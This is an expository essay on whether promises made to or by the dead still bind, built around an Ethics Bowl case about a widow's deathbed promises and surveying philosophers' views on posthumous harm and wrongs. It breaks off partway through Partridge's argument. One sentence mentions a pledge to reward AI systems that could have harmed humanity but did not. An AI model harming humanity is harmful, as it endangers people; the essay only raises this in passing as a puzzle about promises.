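# Whether promises made to the dead, or by them, still bind

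## When a promise outlasts a death

Usually the person who makes a promise and the person who receives it are both alive when it is due, and the recipient can insist on it, complain if it is broken, or let the matter drop. But either of them can die first. People promise the dying to look after a parent or a house, borrowers die in debt, and founders make commitments that their institutions still carry out a century later. Moral philosophers and lawyers ask whether promises like these still bind, whom they bind, and who could complain if somebody broke them.

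*The Wishes of the Dead*, a short case from the National High School Ethics Bowl for students to debate, raises most of the difficulties. Yvonne and Zaina are in their fifties and have had many happy years together when Yvonne falls terminally ill. Yvonne makes three requests of Zaina and repeats them on her deathbed. The first is that Zaina never drink coffee again, because Yvonne has come to believe, on no real evidence, that caffeine was the main cause of her illness. The second is that Zaina put a large sum of Yvonne's money into a permanent trust that funds only research into the diseases caffeine causes. The third is that Zaina never remarry. Yvonne gives her blessing to other relationships, but she wants marriage to remain something only the two of them had. Zaina promises to do all three.

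Ten years later, Zaina has kept her word but now wonders whether she must continue. Doing without coffee has not made her life much worse, but it seems silly to keep a promise about something so trivial. The trust troubles her more. There is still no conclusive evidence that caffeine causes chronic disease, and the money, which the law reserves for that one purpose, is going to waste when it could do more good elsewhere. Her partner of several years has now proposed, and she would like to say yes.

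### The people in a promise

Some of the vocabulary for such a case comes from contract law. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that Open Casebook's *Introduction* reprints in part, defines a promise as a showing of intention to act or refrain from acting, made in a way that lets the other person fairly take it as a commitment. The person who shows the intention is the promisor, the person who receives it is the promisee, and anyone else who would gain from the performance is a beneficiary. Zaina is therefore the promisor of all three promises and Yvonne the promisee.

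The beneficiaries are harder to identify, and they differ from promise to promise. The trust has the clearest ones, namely the researchers it pays and perhaps coffee drinkers who would learn something from the results. The coffee promise looks like an attempt to protect Zaina's own health, so if anyone gains from it, the promisor does. No living person obviously gains from Zaina's staying unmarried, so if that promise benefits anyone, it benefits Yvonne, who is dead.

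Benefiting from a promise does not give a person control over it. In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example, repeated in Pomona College's teaching notes on his essay, of one person promising another to look after the other's mother. The mother gets the care, but her child holds the right to it and can insist on it or waive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights describes a person whose spouse holds a winning lottery ticket. That person may badly want the lottery to pay out, but has no right that it pay the spouse. Hart's example becomes awkward if the child dies first, because the mother needs care as much as before, but the person who held the right to it is dead.

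The child was owed a directed obligation, meaning one owed to somebody in particular. De Kenessey (2024) gives the example of his obligation to phone his mother on her birthday, which he owes to her. Someone who gleefully stamps on another person's sand castle also wrongs its builder, besides doing wrong. Some duties lack this direction. According to the encyclopedia's entry on rights, affluent people may have a duty to give to charity, but they owe it to no specific recipient. When there is a particular victim, apology and compensation are normally in order, and *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* attributes the practical difference to the special standing of the person who has the claim. Promises are the standard example of directed obligations. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts them with the duty not to harm, which everyone owes to everyone, whereas a promisor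 owes performance only to the people who have her promise.

The promisee can also end the obligation by releasing the promisor from her word. Hart gave this kind of control a central place, writing that while the promise stands, the promisee has "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over one piece of the promisor's conduct. Had Yvonne recovered, she could have released Zaina by telling her to forget about the coffee. When Yvonne died, Zaina lost the person with the best claim to complain of a breach, who was also the only person who could release her. A widow who thinks only about the missing complaint will conclude that she is free, but if she thinks only about the missing release, she may feel bound for life.

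Zaina inherited the furniture, but she probably did not inherit Yvonne's power to release her from her promises. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan*, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can release. If Zaina inherited Yvonne's power, she would be in that position, as both promisor and promisee, and could cancel all three promises as soon as they became a nuisance. Several recent philosophers defend promises to oneself against Hobbes, but giving Zaina the power would still protect Yvonne's wishes very poorly. If anyone holds it now, it should be someone else, and there is no candidate in the case.

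### Four situations

Yvonne's death leaves a promisor without a promisee. Other deaths leave other gaps.

| Who has died | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The promisee | Zaina promises Yvonne never to remarry, and Yvonne dies | The person who could insist on the promise or release Zaina from it |
| The promisor | A man promises to repay his neighbour's loan and dies before he does | The person who undertook to act |
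| Both | A landowner promises a neighbour that a path will stay open, and a century later other families own both farms | Everyone who took part in the promise |
| Someone who left a wish that nobody promised to follow | Zed makes it clear that he wants cremation, and nobody gives him their word | The promise itself |

A case can move from one row to another. Yvonne asked for a trust in perpetuity, so if it lasts, it will still be funding caffeine research after Zaina has also died. Whoever runs it then will be carrying out a promise they can't discuss with either woman.

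Zed's survivors may have a reason to cremate him even if nobody promised to. Heathwood (2026), who gives the example in *Posthumous Harm*, finds it plausible that they have at least some reason, and offers several possible explanations. Burying Zed might violate his rights, do something to his property without his consent, or simply go against what he wanted. It might also break a promise, but only if someone made him one.

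Courts sometimes have to decide whether an instruction binds the person who receives it. A probate opinion from the New Jersey Courts concerns Peter, who left the residue of his estate (the property remaining after debts and particular gifts) to Chinh and added that he knew Chinh would carry out his instructions. The dispute was about what Peter probably meant. He might have intended an outright gift, which would have disinherited his wife of many decades and his five other children, or he might have wanted Chinh to hold the property in trust for the whole family. His words expressed confidence in Chinh, but it was much less clear whether they also imposed a duty.

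The phrase "a promise to the dead" can also mislead, because philosophers who write about such promises usually mean ones that the dead received while they were alive. Yvonne, for example, was alive when she asked for Zaina's word and got it. A promise that a widow first makes at a graveside is stranger, because the dead can neither accept it nor turn it down. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, compares a promise to a gift, which the other person must accept or at least not turn down.

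### Obligation, direction and enforcement

Suppose Zaina accepts the proposal. This raises three questions: whether she was obliged to refuse it, to whom she owed that refusal, and whether anyone could have held her to it. People treat these as one question because pointing to a living promisee usually answers all three. If Yvonne were alive and Zaina broke a promise to her, Yvonne would be both the person wronged and the person who would protest.

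Enforcement is the easiest question to settle. The English common law traditionally gives no remedy for a bare promise, one for which the promisor received nothing of value, or "consideration," in exchange. Zaina received no consideration for her promise, but that settles very little about whether she has an obligation. People owe one another many things, such as lifts to the airport, that no court would enforce.

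Philosophers disagree most about whom the obligation is owed to. Taylor (2021), in *Promises to the Dead*, argues that breaking a promise cannot wrong a promisee who has since died, though it could wrong people who are still living. If he is right, Zaina may have a reason to stay unmarried without owing it to Yvonne. *Our obligation to the dead* argues instead that the living do have obligations to the dead, and may discharge them by remembering who the dead were and what they did. Someone could accept that Zaina ought to keep her promise and still not know whom she would let down by breaking it.

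The trust differs from the promise about marriage because the law enforces it. The money can go only to caffeine research, even though Zaina now thinks the arrangement is irresponsible. Her own part may be over, since she promised to set the trust up and did so. Trust law would keep the money there even if she no longer owed Yvonne anything. The law may therefore keep enforcing an arrangement that no longer rests on any duty of hers, while she may still have a duty about marriage that nobody can enforce.

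### What death is assumed to do

How strange this looks depends on what happens to a person at death. The usual working assumption, and the one that makes the problem hardest, is that the person stops existing. Heathwood adopts a strong version of it, setting aside even the possibility that people continue to exist for a while as corpses, so that after the moment of death no one is left to harm.

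If Yvonne were still conscious somewhere after her death, most of the puzzle would disappear. News of the wedding could distress her. She would still be the promisee, with her own grounds for complaint, and she might forgive Zaina or release her from the promise. Zaina would be roughly in the position of someone who cannot contact a friend. She could not ask for release and might not be sure what the friend would say, but she would know whom she risked betraying. If death is the end of Yvonne, Zaina cannot be sure whom she would be betraying, if anyone, and whatever binds her must do so after Yvonne has ceased to exist.

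### Questions to put to a particular case

Five questions help in judging a promise that outlasts a death. They work best in this order because the answers to the early questions determine which later ones matter.

1. Who has died? In Zaina's case only the promisee has, so the person who gave her word is still there to act on it. Where the promisor has died, someone has to show first that there is anybody left to bind.

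2. What grounded the promise? Philosophers disagree about whether a promise binds because of the trust it invites, the social practice it belongs to, or the authority it gives the promisee. Some of these grounds may survive a death better than others.

3. Who can complain now? It might be the dead person, a beneficiary, relatives who heard the promise, or nobody. A researcher who was counting on a grant from the trust has a more obvious grievance than anyone could have about a cup of coffee.

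4. Who has taken over the promisor's position? An heir, an institution or a later generation may hold the assets or the office of the person who promised, and may or may not have taken on the promise with them. Zaina has no successor yet. The trust will need people to run it after her.

5. What could end the obligation? Release is the ordinary way, and Yvonne can no longer give it. That leaves the terms of the promise itself, changes in circumstances that neither woman foresaw, and the competing claims of the living, which Zaina suspects may matter more than the wishes of the dead.

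The hardest case is a pledge to reward AI systems that could have harmed humanity but did not. Everyone who made the pledge may die before the reward is due, and it is far from obvious who would then owe it.

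## Whether events after death can be bad for the person who died

If Zaina's wedding would be bad for Yvonne, it is easy to explain what is wrong with it. Zaina would be hurting someone she loved by breaking a promise to her. The philosopher Thomas Nagel explained deathbed promises this way in 1970, writing that breaking one "is an injury to the dead man" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death*, 2002). Luper builds on this idea, arguing that the dead have moral standing because some events after people die are good or bad for them.

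Yvonne has been dead for ten years, which raises the problem of whether anything can benefit or harm a person who is dead. Heathwood has the impression that most people, when asked, say no. He mentions a recent paper on compensation that uses killing as the obvious case of a harm that nobody can make up to the victim, without arguing for it.

Philosophers dispute whether there is posthumous harm, meaning something bad for a person because of an event after their death. "Harm" may be too strong a word. Fred Feldman, whom Heathwood quotes, suspected that nobody can harm a person who no longer exists, but he thought an event after that person's existence ended might still be bad for them. That possibility would be enough reason for Zaina to hesitate.

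Whether dying is bad for the person who dies is a separate question. On the leading view, Yvonne's death was bad for her if her life would have been better had she died later. Someone can accept that view and still deny that anything after her death makes a difference to her. In *Posthumous harms*, Christopher Belshaw finds it surprising that so many philosophers expect the two questions to have the same answer.

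### What the theories of well-being imply

A theory of well-being is an account of what is good or bad for a person in itself, not just through its effects. Zed wanted to be cremated, but his survivors bury him instead. The three main kinds of theory differ on whether this is bad for him.

According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. Zed feels nothing when his survivors bury him, so the burial is not bad for him. Feldman devised a variant on which a pleasure is worth more if what the person is pleased about is true, and less if it is false. If Zed used to enjoy the thought that he would be cremated, the burial makes that past pleasure worth less.

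Desire satisfactionism is the theory that it is good for people when what they want happens and bad for them when it doesn't, whether or not anyone finds out. Zed wanted to be cremated but was buried, so the unrestricted form of the theory implies that the burial is bad for him.

Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whatever their attitude to them, so whether events after death can be bad for someone depends on what the list includes. Many lists include knowledge, which suggests that false belief should count as bad. Heathwood imagines the actor Christopher Walken dying this year in the belief that Quentin Tarantino will win an Oscar next year. If Tarantino loses, Walken's life contains one more false belief than if he had won. Likewise, if Zed died trusting his survivors to cremate him and they buried him, his life contains one more false belief. This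 seems a slight misfortune, and he would have avoided it if he had died expecting them to ignore his wishes. If the list includes dishonour, the burial could count as a more serious misfortune.

Philosophers have not agreed on a theory of well-being from which to derive an answer, and some choose a theory partly because of what it implies about the dead. Ben Bramble, for instance, counts it in hedonism's favour that it rules out posthumous harm.

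### The argument from unfelt harm

The most important argument for posthumous harm doesn't require anyone to pick a theory first. It has two premises.

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on that person's experience.
2. If that is so, then an event that happens after a person's death can be bad for that person.

The argument that posthumous harm is possible uses a comparison that goes back at least to Aristotle. He reported that people think good and evil can come to a dead man just as they can to a living man who is unaware of them, and he gave as examples honours, dishonours and the fortunes of a man's children.

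The first premise denies the Experience Requirement, the claim that an event is good or bad for a person only if it affects that person's experience. The requirement has some appeal. Shelly Kagan asked how something could benefit a person without altering her. But Nagel described a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him, while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out and never suffers. If the Experience Requirement is true, none of this is a misfortune for him, which is hard to believe.

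Robert Nozick's experience machine gives another reason to doubt that an event must affect a person's experience to be bad for them. In this thought experiment, a person floats in a tank with electrodes on the brain that produce whatever experiences the person would like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Someone else has exactly the same experiences by really writing the novel and making the friend. Many people judge the second life better for the person who lives it, although neither person could tell from their experiences which life they had. If that judgment is right, well-being does not depend on experience alone.

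Some philosophers keep the requirement anyway. In *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, Hauskeller (2017) thinks that if his wife were secretly unfaithful and he never found out, she would wrong him but not harm him. On his view, harming someone is like kicking or kissing them, because they have to be there and something has to happen to them, but we can wrong people, just as we can remember them, without affecting them. His position is consistent, but it commits him to saying that Nagel's man is no worse off than a man with the same experiences and real friends.

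Joel Feinberg, who wrote some of the earliest extended work on the subject in the 1970s, observed that the law rarely treats a dead man as having interests that defamation could injure, apparently on the maxim that what he doesn't know can't hurt him. Anyone who doubts posthumous harm only for that reason should accept it, and the second premise with it, on giving up the Experience Requirement. But another reason for doubt is that Nagel's man is alive while his friends mock him, whereas Yvonne will not be alive on the day of the wedding.

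### Nobody there to harm

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has. His argument also applies to everything that happens after death, because harm needs someone to suffer it and the person who died no longer exists.

The principle at work is the Existence Requirement: an event is intrinsically bad, or bad in itself, for someone at a time only if that person exists at that time. The requirement is limited to intrinsic badness because an event can have bad effects on someone who did not exist when it happened. Suppose a company dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later, and the waste makes him ill. The dumping was bad for Jules, but only because it caused an illness that he had once he existed. The wedding will not lead to any later illness or grief for Yvonne, so it is not bad for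 her in the way the dumping was bad for Jules.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty. Even if we can say true things about Socrates now, such as that he feels no joy, it makes little sense to ask how well he is doing. A person in dreamless sleep might have a welfare level of zero, meaning they are doing neither well nor badly. A bag of concrete has no welfare level at all, and the same seems true of the dead. If Yvonne has no welfare level on the wedding day, the wedding can't lower it.

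### When the harm would happen

Most believers in posthumous harm reply that the person did exist at the time that matters. According to antemortemism, Yvonne suffers the harm before her death, when she wanted Zaina to stay unmarried. George Pitcher set out this view in 1984, and Feinberg adopted it that year. Geoffrey Scarre defends it in *The vulnerability of the dead* (2013) and points out that many critics misread it. Pitcher and Feinberg agree that a person who does not exist cannot suffer anything. Only the event that does the harm comes after the death.

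Pitcher's main example, which Hauskeller retells, is about the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Suppose that a genetic condition had made this early death inevitable. Berkeley loved his son, so it was against his interests that William was going to die young, whether or not Berkeley knew, because he cared about the boy's life itself. If Berkeley had died first, he would never have learned of William's death, but while he lived he would still have had the misfortune of being the father of a boy who was going to die young.

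Pitcher denied that this means William's death acts backward in time on his father. He compared it with a fact about Ronald Reagan, who was president when Pitcher wrote. If the world were destroyed during the next presidency, it would be true during Reagan's own term that he was the second-to-last president. The destruction would make that description of Reagan correct without changing him. In Heathwood's example, Mia announces that she is smoking her last cigarette, then lights another five years later. The earlier cigarette turns out not to have been her last, though nothing travelled back in time to alter it. Yvonne's wish was also about the future, so later events settle whether it came true.

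James Stacey Taylor, who rejects posthumous harm, accepts that such cases are unproblematic but says that those who believe in it still have to show that harm works in the same way. Heathwood thinks they can do so in two steps. First, burying Zed makes it true that his earlier desire was a frustrated one, which everybody can accept. Second, if having a frustrated desire is bad for a person while they have it, Zed was badly off in that respect while he was alive. Neither step involves a cause that comes after its effect.

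The reply seems right about causation, but it does not settle the deeper disagreement. Walter Glannon takes harm to be a real change for the worse in a person's body or mind, and David Velleman objects that we think of how well someone is doing now as a fact about the present, not a relation to the future. A philosopher who thinks this will not accept Heathwood's second step. Scarre answers that such critics assume what they need to prove, since they measure well-being by the person's inner condition and then report that it has not changed.

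Hauskeller argues instead that if it is already true that Barack Obama was the second-to-last president, then no president can follow Donald Trump, and the future is fixed. That doesn't seem to follow, because it can be true that Zaina will remarry even though she is free to refuse. Anyone still suspicious of the idea could say that a desire becomes frustrated only when the event occurs. Heathwood suspects that this view has problems, but backward causation is not one of them.

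Joan Callahan objected that Antemortemism assigns blame at the wrong time. If a negligent mortician harms Zed, and Zed suffers the harm while alive, the mortician would seem to deserve blame years before he has done anything. Raymond Belliotti replied that we can hold the mortician responsible only once he has been negligent, even if the harm occurred earlier.

#### Harm after death, or at no time

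It may seem more natural to say that when events after death harm a person, the harm also occurs after death. Defenders of this view, called Postmortemism, must either identify somebody who suffers the harm or accept that there can be harm with nobody to suffer it.

Several philosophers have looked for something to stand in for the dead person as the subject of harm. In the 1970s Feinberg proposed that the true victims of harm are a person's interests, which can outlast the person. He gave this up in 1984 because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling posits a "Human Subject" that always exists, though not physically, and Christopher Frugé once suggested that people continue after death as abstract objects. Heathwood replies that it is hard to see how a dead person could become an abstract object, and that if he doesn't become one, it is unclear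 why its misfortunes should be his. Such an object also isn't conscious, so it is doubtful that anything could be good or bad for it. Belliotti offers a more familiar substitute, the story of a person's life, which later events can continue. But he concedes that spoiling the story is not the same as harming the person.

Harriet Baber rejects the Existence Requirement, so she does not need the victim to exist at the time of the harm. In *Value after death*, Frugé (2022) argues about what it takes for a person to possess value at a time, and Heathwood now groups him with Baber. Their view has an odd consequence for the living. For example, Fabienne recently became a baseball fan and wishes the Los Angeles Dodgers had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. If a frustrated desire is bad for her at the time the desire is about, then the Dodgers' defeat was already bad for her in 2018, before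 she cared about baseball.

Another view, atemporalism, is that posthumous events are bad for people but at no particular time. This can't be true of everything bad, since a headache is bad for someone while it lasts. Limiting the view to posthumous events looks ad hoc, because ridicule would then be bad for living people when it happens but bad for dead people at no time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better-motivated version, for the badness of death itself. To say that Sam's death was bad for him is to compare the total welfare in his life with the total in the life he would otherwise have had. That comparison has no date, just as the fact that six is less than seven has no date. Someone could say the same about the wedding and Yvonne's life, but would first have to explain why the wedding lowers the total. If it does so by frustrating one of her desires, then that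 desire has a date, and the view is close to Antemortemism.

### Which desires count

The standard explanation of how posthumous events can be bad for people is the desire-frustration account. On this account, a state of affairs after someone's death harms that person when, and because, it frustrates one of their desires. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) borrows an example from David Boonin. Alice wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, but after she dies her husband Ted flushes them down the toilet. On the desire-frustration account, Ted has harmed her by keeping her ashes from ending up on the mountain. People who accept the account need only think that frustrating some desires is bad for people, not that desires are all there is to well-being.

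An account of posthumous harm can easily count too many events as harms. Pitcher roughly defined an event as harming people when it goes against their more important desires or interests. Walter Ott calls this definition "false and useless" in *Are There Duties To The Dead* (Philosophy Now). He applies it to a Mrs White, who built her life around her business. Under the definition, she is harmed if the business fails after her death.

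Defenders usually respond by narrowing the range of desires that count. They can leave out foolish desires, such as to spend one's life counting blades of grass, and wicked ones, such as to set fire to a cat, without giving up the cases of Zed and Alice. Asker notes that some theorists exclude ill-informed desires too. On that view, a believer in posthumous harm could hold that the wedding is bad for Yvonne but a cup of coffee is not, because her wish that Zaina give up coffee rested on no real evidence.

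Derek Parfit's example of the stranger is harder to deal with. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never seeing them again. Later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never learns of it. If every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible.

One remedy, Parfit's own, is to count only people's desires about themselves and their own lives. Zed's remains are his, so his wish still counts. Yvonne's wish about marriage probably counts too, because it concerns what her own marriage was to be, but her wish about the research trust is less clearly about her. Another remedy is to count only aims, meaning things a person has acted to bring about. Parfit's wish for the stranger to be cured fails this test because he did nothing to bring it about,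 whereas Zed at least made his wish known. All three of Yvonne's requests would pass, since asking someone for a promise is a way of trying to bring something about.

Mark Overvold, a desire satisfactionist, counted toward a person's welfare only desires for events that cannot happen at a time unless that person exists at that time. This excludes desires about what happens after one's death, such as a wish about one's own funeral. He adopted the restriction because he could not see how anything after a person's existence could contribute to that person's interests, so it is not independent evidence against posthumous harm.

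Scarre thinks that even Parfit's remedy excludes too many wishes. Aristotle presumably wanted his son Nicomachus to be happy after Aristotle's death. If he loved the boy for the boy's own sake, his wish was about Nicomachus, not himself, and a strict rule would exclude it. The same rule would count the wish of a father who cared about the child only as *his* son, which seems perverse. Scarre would ask instead how closely the person identified with what they wanted. Someone who had devoted her life to saving Venice would have a stake in whether the city survived her, although most people who hope it survives would not. This test suits the many deathbed promises that concern other people, such as a promise to look after someone's children.

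Scarre also tests the account on two lives. In the first, King Priam of Troy dies content while the Greek fleet is still at sea, and the Greeks then destroy his family and his city. Most of us don't feel that dying in time made everything turn out well for Priam. In the second, a painter whom Scarre calls Vin Gough craves critics' approval, dies poor and miserable, and becomes famous afterwards. His ambition is fulfilled, yet it sounds strained to say that his life went better than he knew. Scarre's explanation is that how a life feels and what it achieves both matter, but that the most striking thing about the painter's life is his misery, while in Priam's it is the collapse of what he built. This is plausible, but it suggests that events after death may matter rather little compared with what a person felt while alive.

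### The boy and the roller coaster

Richard Brandt asked readers to suppose that his son, at six, decides to celebrate turning fifty by riding a roller coaster, but no longer wants to when the day comes. Nobody thinks that his family should put him on the ride for his own good, or that he is worse off for staying at home.

Brandt's example, though not meant to be about the dead, is awkward for anyone who thinks that frustrated desires can harm them, because Yvonne, Zed and Alice no longer have their desires either. Whatever excuses the family from arranging the ride might also excuse Zed's survivors from cremating him. Heathwood considers four responses to the case.

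The simplest limit is to count a desire only if the person still has it when it is fulfilled or frustrated. The son has lost his desire, so he isn't harmed. But believers in posthumous harm can't accept this limit, because nobody has desires after death. Burkett (2026) notes that some philosophers insist on such a limit, and that it automatically rules out posthumous harm if people stop existing when they die.

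A friendlier reply is that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to go for a walk this evening, but only if I still want to when evening comes. If I then prefer to stay in, I have lost nothing. The boy's wish for the ride was presumably like that, but Zed's wish for cremation was not, since nobody wants cremation only on condition of still wanting it while dead. But suppose someone had asked the boy at six whether he wanted the ride even if he no longer wanted it at fifty, and he had shouted yes. The believer then has to accept that missing the ride is to some extent bad for him at fifty, and that still seems wrong.

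Boonin accepts this result and tries to make it easier to accept. In Asker's account of his view, a man named Chris has wanted for years to hear rock music on his fiftieth birthday, whatever his tastes might be by then, but shortly beforehand he comes to prefer easy listening. Playing him easy listening makes his remaining life go better, but it makes his life as a whole go worse in one respect, because it frustrates his long-held desire. Boonin thinks the result stops looking absurd once we distinguish these two measures.

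Asker disagrees, using the case of Andy, who wants a particular poem read at his eightieth birthday party but, after thinking it over, decides on a different one. While he wants each poem, he wants it unconditionally. A few days before the party, he has a stroke that leaves him unable to have any desires about poetry. His remaining life will go equally well with either poem. If both desires count equally towards his life as a whole, then his well-being gives his family no reason to choose one poem over the other. But surely they should read the one he settled on. Asker gets the same result when the poem is for a funeral instead, where there is no remaining life at all.

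She therefore prefers to distinguish giving up a desire from losing it. A desire no longer counts if the person changes their mind, but it still counts if a stroke or death takes it from them. She supports this by comparing desires with promises, which stop binding once the promisee changes their mind and releases the promisor.

In an apparent counterexample, also from Parfit, a young Russian socialist makes his wife promise not to let him keep the land he will inherit, because he wants it to go to the poor and fears that his ideals will fade. They do fade, and he asks her to let him keep the land. Many people feel that she should still hold him to the plan. Asker attributes this feeling to the good that giving the land away would do the poor, since the feeling largely disappears if the man wanted to keep the land when he was young and wants to give it away when he is older.

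On her view Yvonne's wish still counts, because she never changed her mind. Heathwood finds this distinction inadequate as it stands. Suppose the boy lost his wish for a roller-coaster ride by hitting his head. He did not change his mind, but his family still seems free to ignore the wish on his fiftieth birthday. Andy's wish, however, still seems to count after his stroke. The difference may be that the man of fifty has a present view about how to spend his birthday, which competes with the child's, whereas Andy has no present view about poems and the dead have none about anything. If so, the distinction needs an amendment that would support counting the wishes of the dead.

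Another problem, raised by Douglas Portmore, is that the distinction can make the outcome depend on luck. Burkett describes someone who wavers daily between burial and cremation and happens to die on a burial day. It seems arbitrary that this one day should decide what is good for him. Asker replies that a believer needs to identify only some cases of posthumous harm, and can require that the desire be long-standing and stable. With that requirement, however, the account cannot settle many real cases, because people often form their last wishes late and in distress. Yvonne did repeat her requests, which shows some constancy, but it is not clear over how long a period.

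The remaining reply is that missing the ride does harm the son, but the harm is in the past and we may reasonably disregard it. A case from Parfit makes this seem less strange. A patient wakes in hospital and learns that he either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of equally painful surgery tomorrow. He will remember neither. He would prefer to have had the ten hours yesterday, although that means much more pain. If past harms matter so little to us, we can disregard the harm to the son.

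This would allow for posthumous harm, but the harm would give Zaina no reason to keep her word, since she could agree that the wedding makes Yvonne's life worse and reply that it is all in the past. Heathwood suggests some answers. Other people may not be entitled to discount a person's past harms as that person would, the preference may make sense for pain but not for frustrated desires, and past harms may matter less without ceasing to matter. But each answer also gives the boy's old wish some weight again. Someone who believes in posthumous harm and wants it to explain why Zaina should keep her word would do better to hold that a change of mind cancels a desire but death does not.

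### Harms that do not depend on desire

Someone could avoid the puzzles about desires by holding that certain things are bad for people whether or not they mind. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that degradation is one of them. In her central case, as Heathwood describes it, someone sexually abuses a woman in a coma. The woman experiences nothing, but the abuse degrades her and is bad for her. Levenbook then argues that abusing a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is. In the abstract of *Welfare and Harm After Death* (2013), she claims only to have shown that events after a person stops existing can affect that person's welfare, which many people regard as necessary but not sufficient for harm.

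Accounts like hers make the timing problem worse. An Antemortemist can at least use Yvonne's desire to date the harm. But if ridicule after death is bad even for a man who never cared what people thought of him, there is no obvious moment in his life when it was bad for him. Immanuel Kant wrote that someone who spreads a falsehood about him a hundred years from now "injures me right now", but he did not explain why the injury happens now rather than at some other time. Levenbook avoids the question of when the harm occurs. Heathwood thinks she is not entitled to avoid it, because a failure to answer it would be a reason to give up the belief in posthumous harm.

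The other common complaint is that these accounts judge how well people's lives go by standards that may mean nothing to them. Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. This counts against the claim that posthumous mockery is bad for the man who never cared. It has much less force against the claim that a broken promise is bad for the person who asked for it, since people usually ask for promises about things that matter to them.

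### How much harm, and what the promise adds

If posthumous events can harm people, it is not obvious when the harm stops. Hauskeller imagines writing a masterpiece that somebody destroys after his death. Two hundred years later a copy turns up and makes him famous, and after a thousand years everyone has forgotten him again. His life would turn out bad, then good, then bad, and its value would never be settled. Benjamin Kultgen, in *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022), uses a similar thought to argue against posthumous harm altogether. If people can be harmed after death, enough small harms over a long enough period could mean that someone who was extremely well off while alive had a life not worth living.

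Yvonne's permanent trust is an example of this, since the trustees might disappoint her slightly every year for centuries. Someone who believes that events after death can harm the dead can reply that few people care about the distant future as much as the near one. Scarre suggests that Troy's fall would have been less bad for Priam, or not bad at all, if it had happened a hundred years after his death rather than the following year. Aristotle also thought that events after death affect people much less than similar events during life. But the reply does not cover people who want something to last forever, such as poets who hope for immortal fame and perhaps founders of perpetual trusts.

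The July 2026 revision of the Stanford entry still describes the desire-based case for posthumous harm as controversial, and Heathwood ends his survey unsure whether such harm is real. The case looks respectable to me only as a conditional argument, which succeeds if frustrated desires can be bad for people who never learn of them.

 That condition is the point on which the two sides differ most, and the objections about time and causation do less to separate them.

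Even someone who believes that events after death can be bad for the person who died needs more than harm to explain why Zaina's promise still binds. On the desire-frustration account, burying Zed is bad for him in the same way that the wedding is bad for Yvonne, though nobody promised him anything. The wedding would have frustrated Yvonne's wish about marriage even if she had never told anyone about it. Zaina presumably thinks that giving her word made a difference. Treating betrayal as bad in itself comes closer to explaining why it would, because Zaina can betray Yvonne's trust only if Yvonne placed it in her. But betraying people is a way of wronging them, so this explanation works only if Zaina can still wrong Yvonne.

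## Whether the dead can be wronged or have rights

You wrong someone when you break a duty you owe them, even if this doesn't make their life any worse. Bowen (2022), in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, gives an example of harmless promise-breaking. You promise to meet a friend at a bar and don't turn up, so he leaves before having a drink and gets a lot of work done the next day. You may have done him a favour, but he can still complain that you broke your word.

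Slander can work the same way. In *The vulnerability of the dead*, Scarre imagines telling unflattering lies about a man who never hears of them and loses nothing by them. The speaker may not know whether the man is still alive, and it is hard to believe that the answer changes how badly the speaker has behaved. Barbara Baum Levenbook, whom Heathwood quotes, observes that people generally resist the idea of posthumous wrongs less than that of posthumous harms. Her examples are slander, failing to honour a contract and betraying a deathbed promise.

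*Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* reports that most people think it wrong to break a deathbed promise, and asks whether this is because the dead can be harmed or merely because the promise-breaker lacks respect for others. If harmless wrongs are possible, another answer is that the dead can be wronged without being harmed, as Yvonne might be by Zaina's wedding.

### From wrongs to harms, and back

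Some philosophers argue that the dead can be harmed because they can be wronged. The most familiar way to wrong people is to harm them wrongfully, and some moral theories recognise no other way. If burying Zed wrongs him, perhaps that is because it harms him. But if one of Heathwood's other explanations, such as Zed's rights, accounts for the wrong, then the wrong is not evidence that Zed was harmed.

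He also warns that the missing-subject objection may count against posthumous wrongs as well as posthumous harm. Someone who accepts the Existence Requirement for harm may also think that people can be wronged only while they exist. A reader who is convinced that only harm could explain posthumous wrongs, but still can't believe in posthumous harm, may conclude that there are no posthumous wrongs either.

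James Stacey Taylor draws that conclusion. He allows that there can be "wrongdoing that refers to the dead", but he denies that the dead person is wronged. On his view, if it is wrong for Zaina to remarry, an accurate description of the wrong will mention Yvonne, just as a description of a forged banknote mentions the bank.

Scarre replies, as he does about harm, that the victim is the person as they were when alive. Zaina would wrong the Yvonne who asked for and received the promise. What counts as a wrong then depends on what the person cared about in life. Giving a body to medical research wrongs someone who objected to it, but not someone who didn't mind. Archaeologists may wrong the people whose graves they open, if those people had a right to decide what happened to their remains, even if the archaeologists are right that the dead don't suffer.

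This reply is more convincing for wrongs than for harms. People who slander a man behind his back wrong him even if nothing in him changes for the worse, so critics of Antemortemism can't rule out a wrong just because nothing in the living person changed for the worse. Their objection then rests only on the claim that a victim must exist when the wrongdoer acts. The case of Jules seems to count against that claim, because the company that dumped toxic waste near his future home seems to have wronged him before he existed. But unlike the dead, Jules existed after the act and fell ill.

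### Partridge on respect for the dead

In 1981, the philosopher Ernest Partridge accepted that the dead are beyond harm but argued that people should still keep promises to them.

1. People have an interest in something only if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out.
2. Nothing that happens after a death changes any moment of the life that has ended, so the dead can neither gain nor lose.
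3. The dead therefore have no interests, and nobody can harm them.
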